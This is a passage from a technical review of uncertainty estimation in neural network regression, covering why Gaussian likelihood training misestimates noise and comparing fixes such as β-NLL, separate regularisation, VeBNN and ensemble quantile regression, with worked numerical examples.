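Seitzer and colleagues show the consequence on a very easy task, fitting a sine curve of amplitude 0.4 with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates, while one trained with the Gaussian loss still fit poorly after 10 million.

The failure develops in stages. The network first finds roughly the best straight line, and the predicted variance rises to match the large residuals. Errors above and below the line balance, so this state is fairly stable. Then the network begins to fit the curve at the left, and the variance there falls. If the variance matches the squared error everywhere, the size of each point's gradient for the mean is one divided by its error. An error of 0.01 therefore gives a gradient of 100, while an error of 0.4 gives only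 2.5, so the points that the network already fits well have the most influence on training. In effect, the chance of sampling a given point from the badly fitted region fell from about one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand.

The neglected points may be the important ones. In a task about predicting how an object slides when an agent acts on it, a model trained with the Gaussian loss assigned high noise to a fraction of the data. Seitzer and colleagues found that this fraction contained the physical interactions the model most needed to learn.

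### Memorised points

The opposite failure occurs when the mean passes exactly through a training output. The squared error is then zero, and the loss at that point is just ½ log σ², which has no lower limit. Suppose the true noise variance is 1. Lowering the predicted variance from 1 to 0.0001 reduces the loss at this point from 0 to −4.6. A second measurement at the same input would have an average squared difference of 2 from the memorised one, so its expected loss under the smaller variance is about 10,000.

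Yi and Bessa prove that for a single data point the loss has no finite minimum, and they conclude that joint training of mean and variance tends towards this collapse. The proof does not cover repeated measurements. If one input has the outputs 1 and 3, no mean fits both, and the loss is lowest at a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. But most datasets contain few exact repeats, and a large network can treat similar inputs as unrelated.

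A milder version of this problem occurs without exact memorisation, because the fitted mean still follows some of the noise. In linear regression with constant noise, the average squared training residual is 1 − p/N times the noise variance, where p is the number of features and N the number of points. With 20 features and 100 points, a noise variance estimated from these residuals is therefore 20 per cent too low on average. Neural networks have no such simple formula, but the estimate is again too low.

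In *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) give another reason the variance is hard to learn, which is that training uses small random batches. If a point has no neighbours in its batch, all its information goes into updating the mean, leaving none for estimating the spread. They therefore build batches from neighbouring points and never update the mean and the variance in the same step. They also replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails account for uncertainty in the variance. On four standard datasets, the neighbour batches and the Student-t distribution improved the log-likelihood most.

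### Reweighting the gradient

Seitzer and colleagues change the weights directly. Their loss, β-NLL, multiplies each point's Gaussian loss by a power of its predicted variance:

L_β = Σₙ stop[σ²(xₙ)^β] · [ (yₙ − μ(xₙ))² / (2σ²(xₙ)) + ½ log σ²(xₙ) ].

The "stop" means that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes gradients. This is essential. With β = 1 and no stop, a point's loss would be ½(y − μ)² + ½σ² log σ², which is lowest at a variance of 0.37 whatever the data are. With the stop, the gradients become

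(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β) for the mean,

(σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ^(4−2β)) for the variance.

Setting β = 0 gives the original loss. With β = 1, the gradient for the mean is the same as under squared error, and the network still learns a variance.

Equal weights also have a drawback, because noisier measurements should get less weight. Suppose we measure the same quantity n times with noise variance 0.25 and n times with noise variance 4. The last column of the table gives the variance of the weighted average for each β.

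| β | Pull from an error of 2 at variance 0.25 | The same at variance 4 | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.24/n |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.32/n |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.06/n |

Setting β to 0.5 cuts the imbalance from sixteenfold to fourfold with little loss of precision. This fits Seitzer and colleagues' finding that 0.5 generally gave the best balance of accuracy and log-likelihood. On the sliding-object task, this setting reduced the error of the mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064. On a dataset of building energy use, it reduced the error from 2.25 to 1.12, but training with plain squared error reduced it further, to 0.92. A high predicted variance can mean either real noise or a region that is hard to fit, and a fixed β weights the data the same way in both cases.

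A comparison by Yi and Bessa shows that coverage and log-likelihood can hide the problem. They trained ensembles on the chair images with no shift between training and test. The typical error was 11.3 degrees with the original loss and 0.34 with β = 0.5. Both versions covered about 95 per cent of the test angles, as intended, but the intervals were 48 degrees long with the original loss and only 1.2 with β = 0.5. On the cell images, the original loss had the better log-likelihood (−2.05 against −2.45) although its error was almost four times as large.

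### Penalising the mean and the noise separately

Another repair restricts how complicated each function can be. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, use one network for the mean, with weights θ, and another for the precision (one divided by the variance), with weights φ. They minimise

ρL + (1 − ρ)[ γ‖θ‖² + (1 − γ)‖φ‖² ],

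where L is here the average Gaussian loss per data point. A small ρ means strong regularisation overall, and γ is the share of it that falls on the mean. Varying the two numbers produces five kinds of fit:

- With strong regularisation overall, the mean and the noise are both nearly constant.
- With less regularisation, most of it on the mean, the mean stays too flat and the model explains the remaining variation as noise.
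- With almost no regularisation on the mean, it runs through nearly every training point.
- With almost none on the precision, the predicted noise has spikes that follow individual residuals.
- In a fairly narrow region between these, the mean follows the main trend and the noise varies smoothly.

Unless both the mean and the precision are penalised, the precision can grow without limit. If only the precision is penalised, the mean can pass through all the data while the precision is an arbitrarily large constant, because the proof penalises the slopes of the two functions and a constant has zero slope. If only the mean is penalised, it can still pass through at least one training point, and the precision can grow without limit there.

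The boundaries between these kinds of fit can be sharp. Networks that differed only in their random start sometimes split at the same setting, with some overfitting and others underfitting. An ensemble trained at such a setting would contain both kinds, and part of its epistemic term would arise because some networks fit the scatter as signal and others fit it as noise.

Wong-Toi and colleagues look for the good region only along the line ρ = 1 − γ, which their theory suggests always crosses it. With 20 candidate values each for ρ and γ, this takes 20 training runs instead of 400. The chosen models predicted the mean more accurately than β-NLL on three of six datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. The search evidently failed on the housing data, where the chosen model's mean squared error was 1.22, against 0.32 for β-NLL. The outputs are standardised, so predicting the average for every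 house would score about 1.

They estimated the noise with lower error on five of the six datasets. However, their measure compares the predicted standard deviation with the absolute residual. For Gaussian noise, the average absolute residual is about 80 per cent of the standard deviation, so the measure favours predictions that are about 20 per cent too small.

### Learning the variance from the residuals

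Yi and Bessa call their staged method, mentioned in the previous section, VeBNN, short for variance estimation Bayesian neural network. In detail, it works as follows:

1. Train a network for the mean with a constant variance, which amounts to minimising squared error.
2. Hold the mean fixed and compute the squared residual rₙ = (yₙ − μ(xₙ))² at every training point. Train a second network to predict the distribution of these residuals, whose average is the noise variance.
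3. Hold the variance fixed and train a Bayesian network or an ensemble, starting from the mean already found. This updates the mean and provides the epistemic term.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new residuals if necessary, and keep the round with the highest estimated marginal likelihood.

Step 2 uses a Gamma distribution. If the mean is correct and the noise is Gaussian with variance s², the squared residual is s² times the square of a standard Gaussian variable. That makes it a Gamma variable with shape ½ and mean s². The network outputs a shape a and a rate b at each input and minimises

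Σₙ [ log Γ(a) − a log b − (a − 1) log rₙ + b·rₙ ],

where Γ is the gamma function. The predicted noise variance is a/b. For a group of similar inputs, the gradient for b is zero when a/b equals their average squared residual, so the variance can be right even if the shape is not.

For a fixed mean, the Gamma loss with its shape fixed at ½ and b = 1/(2σ²) equals the Gaussian loss, apart from terms that do not involve σ². Any improvement over the Gaussian loss must therefore come from expressing the variance through a and b and from leaving the shape free.

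The free shape parameter also makes memorisation possible again. A sufficiently flexible network could put a very narrow Gamma peak on each residual, and the loss would again have no lower limit. Yi and Bessa limit this risk in their smaller experiments by stopping training early and using a variance network with only five hidden units. On one larger problem, they tried eight variance network sizes and found little difference.

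Fixing the variance in step 3 makes Bayesian inference much easier. Mean-field variational inference, described in the previous section, failed when it had to learn the mean and variance together. On a concrete-strength dataset, its error was 74 with joint training and 5.6 with VeBNN. However, all posterior samples in VeBNN share one variance function, so the method does not estimate uncertainty in the noise level itself. Any remaining error in the mean also enters the residuals of step 2.

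### A test with known noise

Yi and Bessa checked the noise estimates on their simulated material, where the true noise can be measured from repeated runs. The input is a sequence of 100 deformation steps, and the output is the resulting stress in a small block of composite material. The same deformation produces different stresses in different blocks because each block has particles at random positions.

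When trained on 50 to 1,000 sequences, VeBNN with preconditioned Langevin sampling estimated both the mean and the noise better than the same sampler with joint training. Joint training overestimated the noise and gave epistemic intervals that were too wide. The benefit of VeBNN was greatest when data were scarce. With 50 sequences, the calibration error of the epistemic term was 0.135 for VeBNN and 0.176 for joint training, and with 1,000 sequences it was 0.020 and 0.022.

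An ablation that changed one part of the method at a time suggests that the loss in step 2 is important. The plain Gaussian loss gave the worst results. The table compares the Gamma loss with two modified Gaussian losses. One is β-NLL with β = 0.5, and the other, the "natural" version, describes the Gaussian by μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ².

| Loss in step 2 | Error of the mean, 50 sequences | Error of the mean, 1,000 sequences | Distance from the true distribution, 50 | Distance from the true distribution, 1,000 |
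|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-NLL | 24.7% | 5.8% | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| Natural | 16.3% | 6.1% | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Gamma | 15.1% | 4.8% | 0.021 | 0.007 |

Yi and Bessa present the distance as a measure of the noise estimate, but it also includes the error of the mean. At each point it is

√( (error of the mean)² + (error of the noise standard deviation)² ).

With 1,000 sequences, switching from β-NLL to the Gamma loss lowers the error of the mean by 16 per cent and the distance by 36 per cent. A better mean alone would reduce the distance, but the distance fell by more than the error of the mean, so the noise estimate probably improved as well.

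The number of rounds made little difference. One round already beat joint training, and two were enough to converge on every dataset. With one random start, the first network overfitted the noise, and the second round corrected it. Two rounds took 378 seconds, compared with about 100 for joint training with the same sampler and 410 for trying five values of β with β-NLL.

A second dataset with known noise consists of photographs of faces, each with about 38 guesses of the person's age. VeBNN reduced the distance from 20.4 with joint training to 13.5, but its 95 per cent intervals had only 55 per cent coverage, so a better estimate of the noise does not guarantee an adequate epistemic term.

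### Outside the training data

All these losses are sums over training points, so no term penalises a wrong variance at an input far from all of them. The prediction there depends on how the network extrapolates. The appendix of *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) reports that when the paper's networks were given states that were not in the training data, the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity.

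The shape of the network's output largely determines which of these happens. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its last-layer output z eventually becomes linear along any straight line. If z then rises or falls by 0.5 per unit of distance, it changes by 4 over eight units.

| How z becomes a variance | z rises by 4 | z falls by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(z), so z is the log-variance | Multiplied by 55 | Divided by 55 |
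| log(1 + exp(z)), starting from z = 1 | Multiplied by 3.8 | Divided by 27 |

Both formulas work equally well near the data. With tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the variance eventually approaches a constant, but the training data don't determine that constant either. In an ensemble, the largest predicted variances dominate the average. If five members start with equal variances, and one multiplies its variance by 55 while the other four divide theirs by 55, the aleatoric term rises to about 11 times its starting value.

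A one-dimensional example from Detlefsen and colleagues, which Yi and Bessa reuse, shows how little the training range reveals. The data follow

y = x sin x + 0.3ε₁ + 0.3xε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The true noise variance is 0.09(1 + x²). Yi and Bessa train on inputs from 0 to 10 and test on −4 to 0 and 10 to 14.

Extending the log-variance in a straight line works to the right of the data but fails to the left. At x = 10 the log-variance has a slope of about 0.2, which gives a predicted variance of 20 at x = 14, where the true value is 17.7. The variance doubles between x = 0 and x = 1, so continuing that trend to the left halves it with every unit and gives 0.006 at x = −4. The true value there is 1.53, about 270 times larger, because the noise rises again on the other side of zero. Inferring this rise from data between 0 and 10 requires an assumption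 about the form of the noise, however much data there is.

In Yi and Bessa's experiment, the jointly trained Bayesian networks overestimated the noise from about x = 8, and more so beyond x = 10. VeBNN reduced this overestimate, but they measured the accuracy of the noise estimate only between x = 0 and x = 10. Outside that range they reported log-likelihoods, in which an error in the noise estimate can offset an error in the epistemic term.

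Here, the mean needs a larger allowance for extrapolation error than the noise does. The true mean is −5.4 at x = 10 and 13.9 at x = 14, so a network that kept predicting −5.4 would be off by about 19 at x = 14, more than four noise standard deviations. The epistemic term should account for that error, not the noise variance. Detlefsen and colleagues count it as a fault when the predicted variance fails to rise outside the data, which makes sense for their model because its single variance has to represent both kinds of uncertainty. In a network with a separate epistemic term, the same rise would misrepresent epistemic uncertainty as noise.

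### Choosing the variance far from the data

Since the training data don't determine how the variance extrapolates, several methods set it by design. The simplest, from the reinforcement-learning paper, keeps every predicted variance between the lowest and highest variances found on the training data. This prevents the variance from collapsing or exploding but allows large errors within the limits. In the x sin x example, the limits would be about 0.09 and 9.1, and a variance at the lower limit would still be 17 times too small at x = −4.

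Detlefsen and colleagues blend the network's variance with a preset value η:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν)·σ²_network(x) + ν·η.

The predicted variance is a blend of the model's variance output, weighted by 1 − ν, and η, weighted by ν. The weight ν rises from almost 0 to 1 with the distance from x to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data. Far from these points, the predicted variance should approach η, but it does so only if the first term shrinks to zero. The factor 1 − ν shrinks exponentially with distance, at a rate set by training, while an exponential variance output can grow exponentially. If the output grows faster than 1 − ν shrinks, the predicted variance grows without bound.

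Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, add artificial inputs during training. To generate them, they estimate the density of the training inputs and move real inputs step by step towards lower density until the points lie just outside the data. At these points they penalise the network if its distribution for the precision departs from a chosen prior. In a simple regression test, the predicted noise levelled off at an arbitrary value without the artificial inputs, but adding them near the data brought it to the intended level.

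The method of Segonne and colleagues resembles the noise-contrastive priors discussed earlier, but those priors act on the distribution of the mean and therefore on the epistemic term. Segonne and colleagues train the mean first and then change only the variance.

With either method, the noise variance far from the data is set by convention rather than estimated from observations there. A typical noise level from the training set is a reasonable choice if the noise is probably similar in that region. A deliberately high value makes the total variance less likely to be too low, but it counts the extra uncertainty as aleatoric, which wrongly suggests that more data would not help.

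### When the sensor becomes noisier

A noise shift can make the predicted variance wrong even at inputs that were common in training. Once training ends, σ²(x) depends only on x. Suppose the sensor that records y wears and its noise variance rises from 1 to 4, while the inputs look the same as before. The variance head still predicts 1 in every posterior sample, and the epistemic term does not change. If that term is negligible, a nominal 90 per cent interval contains only 59 per cent of the outcomes.

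Yi and Bessa's material simulations provide an example, although their paper does not use them this way. They simulated blocks of two sizes, and the stresses are noisier in the smaller blocks. A network trained on the larger blocks receives only the sequence of deformations, so given the same sequence for a smaller block, it would predict the larger blocks' noise level.

The head can respond only if something in the input indicates the change. An engineer could add the block size or the sensor's age as an input and train on several values of it. If every training record comes from a new sensor, the age hardly varies, so the data cannot determine its effect. The head then has to extrapolate to old sensors, with the problems described above. If x comes from a worn camera, the grain appears in the image itself, so the predicted variance may well react, but a network that was not trained on grainy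 images has not learned by how much.

Otherwise, detecting the change requires new measurements of y. The squared errors, each divided by the total predictive variance, should average about 1. With 20 outcomes from a Gaussian model, this average has a standard error of 0.32, so a true value near 4 is easy to detect. Detecting a 20 per cent rise in the noise variance at two standard errors takes about 200 outcomes.

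A high average can result from a change in f as well as from a change in the noise. Repeated measurements of the same case can separate the two, because the difference between two independent readings has twice the noise variance, whatever the true mean is. Thirty such pairs give an estimate of the noise variance with a standard error of about 26 per cent. They cannot detect a constant offset in the worn sensor, because it cancels in the difference.

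Retraining on the new records helps only if the inputs distinguish them from the old ones. If half the records have noise variance 1 and half have 4, and the inputs do not show which sensor produced each record, the variance head learns 2.5, which is wrong for both sensors. If the sensor's identity is added as an input, the head can learn both values.

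## How bias and noise cross between the two terms

Even a perfectly trained variance head gives the wrong noise level if the predicted mean is wrong, because it includes the mean's reducible error in the aleatoric term. Noisy training outputs also raise the epistemic term, often correctly, because they leave the fitted mean less certain.

### Bias in the aleatoric term

Fix a predicted mean μ(x), and let the outcomes follow y = f(x) + ε with noise variance s²(x). The error of the prediction is y − μ = ε + (f − μ). Squaring it and averaging over new outcomes gives

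E[(y − μ)²] = s² + (f − μ)²,

because the cross term 2(f − μ)ε averages to zero. As explained earlier, the Gaussian loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals this average, so the best-fitting variance is

σ²(x) = s²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

If the noise variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by 2, the best-fitting variance is 1 + 2² = 5. The 4 that comes from the error in the mean is epistemic, because a better model would remove it, but the variance split counts all 5 as aleatoric.

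*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result. Jiménez and colleagues cite it, but the formula in their main text adds the noise variance to the expected squared error of y, which already includes the noise, so it would give 6 instead of 5 in the example. Their appendix has the correct version.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on two tasks with known noise. In one, they trained a five-member ensemble to fit the curve x(1 + sin x) by minimizing squared error, then fitted a single variance to its residuals. In the other, they took a network already trained to estimate depth from photographs of rooms and added noise to the depth labels.

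| Task | Noise variance | Estimate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.5 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Curve | 8 | 10.54 | 2.54 |
| Depth | 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.095 |
| Depth | 0.25 | 0.344 | 0.094 |
| Depth | 1 | 1.093 | 0.093 |

The depth results match the formula almost exactly. The excess stays the same while the noise variance grows a hundredfold, because the network's own error does not depend on the added noise. (Any noise in the original labels is also part of the excess.)

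The proposed remedy gives each training point its own estimated noise value and forces these values to average zero. This removes the square of the average of f − μ from the estimate but leaves the variance of f − μ across the inputs. A network trained to convergence on squared error usually has an average residual near zero, so in theory the remedy should make little difference. It still lowered the estimate for the curve from 2.53 to 1.77 at a noise variance of 0.5, perhaps because the ensemble was not fully trained.

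An ensemble's total variance can also include the disagreement between its members twice. If every member's variance head fits perfectly, member m predicts a variance of s² + (f − μₘ)². The aleatoric term is the average of these variances, which equals the noise variance plus the squared bias of the ensemble's mean plus the variance of the members' means. The last of these is the epistemic term, which is then added again to get the total. Suppose the true mean is 3, the noise variance is 1 and four members predict means of 1, 3, 5 and 3. Their heads predict variances of 5, 1, 5 and 1, so the aleatoric term is 3. Adding the epistemic term of 2 gives a total of 5, although the averaged prediction has an expected squared error of only 1. In practice, members usually disagree little where there are enough data for the heads to fit this well.

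Overfitting causes the opposite error, a predicted variance that is too low on new data. *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging* (2021) addresses this by rescaling the variance everywhere with a single learned factor. One factor cannot correct a variance that is too high in one region and too low in another.

### An ensemble on a function it cannot follow

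Jiménez and colleagues use the synthetic task from their reference-distribution experiment to show the effect of bias. The noise has variance x⁴, which is only 0.0016 at x = 0.2, but the function oscillates rapidly on the left of the input range. A network that fits a flat line through the oscillations has an average squared bias of about 0.5, about 300 times the noise variance at x = 0.2. Their deep ensemble reversed the two uncertainties in this region, reporting high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty.

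They also found that the bias was often larger than the epistemic term and largely unrelated to it. Their table compares an average deviation with a variance, which have different units, but the ensemble's bias is still larger when the deviation is squared. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average deviation from the true function was 0.147. Its square is 0.022, about three times the epistemic term of 0.007.

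Jiménez and colleagues blame regularization, the constraints that keep a network from following its training data too closely. A shortage of data is at least as good an explanation. Only about three of the 100 training points fall below x = 0.1, where the function completes six oscillations. No network could recover the function from these points, and an ideal observer would report high epistemic uncertainty there. They write that more data do not correct the noise estimate on the left. However, the distance between the ensemble's estimated and true noise levels, averaged over all inputs, fell from 0.235 with 100 points to 0.122 with 500.

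The real-data check used the New York taxi trips. Their true noise is unknown, so the reference was the average predicted variance, about 0.122, of five networks trained on the full training set. The ensemble trained on 1 per cent of the records differed from this reference by only 0.0004 on average. The difference was larger among the 30 per cent of trips with the highest estimated bias, which is consistent with the theory. The bootstrap ensemble's average was 0.009 below the reference, so overfitting may have outweighed bias in that ensemble. The reference networks can have biases of their own, and the check cannot detect a bias that both sets of networks share.

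Jiménez and colleagues also argue that existing epistemic estimates leave out all bias, including bias from the prior, but this is too strong for exact Bayesian inference. If the prior is right, the epistemic term includes the prior's bias on average, though not in every case. Suppose a quantity m has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure it once with noise variance 1. The posterior mean is half the measurement. For a fixed m, its sampling variance is 0.25 and its squared bias is m²/4, which averages 0.25 over the prior. The variance and the average squared bias add up to 0.5, which is the posterior variance and so the epistemic term. If m is 3, however, the expected squared error is 2.5 and the epistemic term is still 0.5.

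### A straight line through a slight curve

Under distribution shift, a bias too small to notice in training can become very large. If we add 0.1x² to the true function in the earlier straight-line example, with 100 standard Gaussian inputs and noise variance 1, the best-fitting line's intercept rises by 0.1, the average of the added term. The line then differs from the true function by 0.1(x² − 1). The square of this difference averages only 0.02 over the training inputs, so the fitted noise variance rises from 1 to about 1.02.

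| Input | True mean minus prediction | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | −0.1 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| x = 3 | 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| x = 10 | 9.9 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.43 |

At x = 10, the prediction is off by about seven times the total standard deviation, and neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric term reflects this error. With 10,000 training points, the epistemic term there falls to 0.01 and the error rises to almost ten times the total standard deviation.

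A variance head would not solve the problem. The best-fitting variance is 1 + 0.01(x² − 1)², which is 1.09 at x = 2 and 99 at x = 10. A head that extrapolated this formula perfectly would cover the error but attribute it to noise. A trained head is unlikely to extrapolate that well, because 100 Gaussian training inputs seldom include any beyond x = 3.

Adding x² to the model would remove the bias and, as shown earlier, raise the epistemic term at x = 10 to about 50, so an error of 9.9 would not be surprising. But with 100 points there is little reason to add the feature, because the true curvature is 0.1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.07. With 10,000 points the standard error falls to 0.007, and a user who tests for curvature will easily find it. A user who fits only the straight line would just see the epistemic term shrink as the data grows.

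*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls this kind of bias a systematic epistemic uncertainty, because it persists even with infinite data until someone corrects the model. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind power forecasting, instead adds a bias term to the variance split and labels it aleatoric. According to the paper, the usual two terms add up to less than the full variance, and the bias term is the difference. This claim fits x = 10 well but is usually wrong within the training range, because the fitted variance there already includes the squared bias.

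### Noise in the epistemic term

Noise reaches the epistemic term because the fitted mean depends on the training outputs. In linear regression, the prediction at x is a weighted sum of them:

μ(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) yᵢ.

If the inputs are fixed and the noise is independent from point to point, the variance of the prediction over repeated experiments is

Var[μ(x)] = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)² s²(xᵢ).

For the straight line, aᵢ(x) = (1 + x·xᵢ)/100, and constant noise of variance s² gives an epistemic term of s²(1 + x²)/100. Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 therefore quadruples this term at every x. The increase is correct because the line can be estimated less precisely from noisier measurements.

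A high epistemic term therefore does not necessarily mean that an input is unfamiliar. The average of 100 readings with noise variance 100 is as uncertain as a single reading with noise variance 1. Halving that uncertainty, measured as variance, takes another 100 readings in the first case but only one in the second. In the first case, a better instrument may cost less than the extra readings.

The variance of a prediction depends on the noise at the training points that influence it. Suppose the noise variance at each training input is xᵢ², so it still averages 1 but is highest at the edges. The variance of the prediction at x = 10 is then about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under constant noise, because the points at the edges influence the slope most. At x = 0, the variance stays at 0.01.

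In some methods, noise raises the epistemic estimate even when it adds no real uncertainty about the mean. In evidential regression, a single network outputs an aleatoric estimate and a number ν that acts as a count of observations, and the epistemic estimate is the aleatoric one divided by ν. Wizgall and colleagues show that the usual training penalty lowers ν more where the noise is higher, a finding they credit to Meinert and colleagues (2023). This can make a noisy region look unfamiliar even when the training data cover it well.

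They suspect a similar effect in ensembles whose members output μ/σ² instead of μ, as in the "natural" loss that Yi and Bessa tested. Each member multiplies this output by its variance to obtain the mean. If two members' outputs differ by 0.1, their means therefore differ by 0.1 when both variances are 1, but by 1 when both are 10.

### Scarce data or noisy data

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, try to find out which of the two causes is responsible at each test input. They compare two estimates of the variance of the fitted mean:

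Ho(x) = σ̂² Σᵢ aᵢ(x)²,

HeC3(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)² ûᵢ².

Ho assumes the same noise everywhere and estimates it as the average squared training residual, σ̂². HeC3 estimates a separate noise level for each training point from ûᵢ, the error at point i when the model is fitted without that point. HeC3 comes from the jackknife, a classical method that leaves out each point in turn and adds up the squared changes in the prediction. Linear regression has an exact formula for these changes, so they can be computed without refitting the model.

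For a neural network, the method uses the output's gradients as features, as in the linearised Laplace approximation, and compresses the large matrices layer by layer.

The ratio of the two estimates, multiplied by σ̂², is a weighted average of the squared errors ûᵢ², with the most weight on the training points that most influence the prediction at x. A high ratio suggests that those points are noisy or that the network fits that region badly, because the errors include both noise and bias.

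The estimators were tested on the curve sin(x)/x against reference values obtained by retraining on 100 simulated datasets. The datasets for HeC3 were completely new each time, while those for Ho kept the same inputs and changed only the noise.

- With Gaussian inputs and constant noise, both estimators agreed well with their references.
- With extra noise around x = 0, HeC3 still matched its reference closely. Ho was too low where the noise was above average and too high elsewhere.
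- With few inputs near x = 0 and constant noise, both again matched their own references, but Ho was far below the total uncertainty where inputs were rare.

In the third test, the ratio was high in the sparse region even though the noise was the same everywhere. This weakens the diagnosis, because a high ratio can come from scarce data as well as from noise. Nodet and George acknowledge that HeC3 combines the effects of resampling the inputs and resampling the noise, and they plan to separate the two effects.

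On Californian house prices, Ho's uncertainty was highest in areas with few districts or with only poor ones, which are rare in the data. HeC3's was highest in densely covered areas where neighbouring districts differ greatly in value. This is plausible, but those differences could come from missing inputs or a poor fit as well as from noise, and the dataset has no reference values.

In a more controlled test, Nodet and George trained networks with squared error to separate handwritten digits into two arbitrary groups. They gave one digit random labels and removed another from the training data. The ratio was higher for the noisy digit than for other images with probability 0.97, while Ho was higher for the missing digit with probability 0.80. When they continued training with clean labels, the ratio also identified the predictions that went from wrong to right, scoring 0.91 on the same scale.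 This is the best evidence that comparing the two estimators can help people choose between cleaning data and collecting more.

Neither Ho nor HeC3 can detect a direction that is absent from the training data. Let S be the sum of the squared training features along some direction, and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights. Ho gives the weight along that direction a variance of σ̂²S/(S + λ)², whereas the Bayesian posterior gives σ̂²/(S + λ). With σ̂² and λ both equal to 1, both variances are about 0.01 at S = 100. At S = 0, Ho gives zero and the posterior gives 1. If a pixel is never lit, the penalty sets its weight to zero in every dataset drawn, so the fitted weight does not vary and HeC3 is also zero.

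### Noise with two peaks

A Gaussian can have the right mean and variance but the wrong shape. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) uses data in which y lies near x³ − 50 or x³ + 50 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 3 around each value. The mean is x³ and the variance is 9 + 50² = 2509. A Gaussian with this mean and variance puts about 58 per cent of its probability within 40 of the mean, where almost no outcomes occur.

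They trained a Bayesian network with a fixed noise variance on 1,000 of these points. Its epistemic uncertainty almost vanished within the training range because the network had correctly identified the mean. This low uncertainty is appropriate for someone who wants to know f(x), but it does not show whether the assumed noise is right. Mutual information, which Guilhoto and colleagues use to measure disagreement, would not show this either, because it is also zero when all the samples agree on the same wrong distribution.

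Cervera and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car approaching a fork in the road. If human drivers steer left half the time and right half the time, the average steering angle takes the car between the lanes. A variance head would at least predict a large variance, but the mean would still be a bad steering angle. By the definitions used here, the scatter is aleatoric when the camera image is the only input, but adding the planned route as an input would remove most of it.

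A normalizing flow can represent both peaks. It passes a simple distribution through an invertible function whose parameters depend on x. On the two-peaked data with only 50 training points, Cervera and colleagues obtained these test log-likelihoods:

| Noise model | Log-likelihood | Best possible for this shape |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, variance fixed at 9 | −144.5 | −141.4 |
| Gaussian, learned variance | −5.4 | −5.3 |
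| Normalizing flow | −3.8 | −3.2 |

Learning the variance brings by far the largest improvement, and the flow adds about 1.6 nats. On real steering data, the flow scored 2.91 and the Gaussian with a learned variance scored 2.76, a difference within the margins of error. Flexibility can also hurt performance: on a task with ordinary Gaussian noise and 20 training points, the flow scored −3.43, compared with −2.70 for the model with a fixed variance.

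### Collecting data to separate the terms

Quantile regression predicts the limits of an interval directly, so it doesn't require choosing a shape for the noise. To learn the 95 per cent quantile, a network minimises the pinball loss, which multiplies the size of the error by 0.95 when the outcome is above the prediction and by 0.05 when it is below. The expected loss is lowest when 95 per cent of outcomes fall below the prediction. For the two-peaked data, the 5 and 95 per cent quantiles are about 54 below and above x³, so the interval between them is 108 wide. The Gaussian 90 per cent interval is 165 wide and contains practically every outcome. Both intervals include the empty region between the peaks.

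Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, train an ensemble of quantile regression networks. The distance between the quantiles represents aleatoric uncertainty, and disagreement between the networks represents epistemic uncertainty. Ansari et al. find that each kind of uncertainty can still appear as the other. Networks trained on small subsamples can each fit the noise in their own few points, which makes them disagree. Where data are missing, the predicted quantiles are arbitrary and can suggest noise that does not exist.

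Since both problems come from a lack of data, they propose to collect more:

1. Train the ensemble and compute both uncertainties over the input space.
2. Rescale the two and add them, so that an uncertain region counts whichever term shows it.
3. If there are several outputs, multiply their maps to keep only the regions that are uncertain for all of them.
4. Collect new data in those regions, retrain and repeat.
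5. Compare the first map with the last. Uncertainty that has disappeared was epistemic, and whatever remains is aleatoric.

The first test used a function of two inputs, with two regions left empty and two others made noisy. The initial epistemic map highlighted all four, but only the noisy regions remained highlighted after one or two rounds of sampling. The second test used a simulated robot arm with no noise, and the training data left out a range of angles for one joint. The aleatoric map wrongly showed noise in that range, and the uncertainty disappeared after four rounds.

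The procedure applies the definition of epistemic uncertainty almost literally. It therefore works when someone can run a simulator or take new measurements at the locations the map indicates, but it does not help with a single prediction that has to be accepted or rejected now. The results are maps without error measures, so they do not show how accurately the method recovers the noise level.

The final step can go wrong in three ways. A region that is both sparse and noisy stays uncertain, and the comparison classifies it as purely aleatoric. Multiplying the maps can hide a region that is uncertain for only one output. If the model is too rigid, its bias remains after any amount of sampling and counts as noise.

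### When the ranking is still useful

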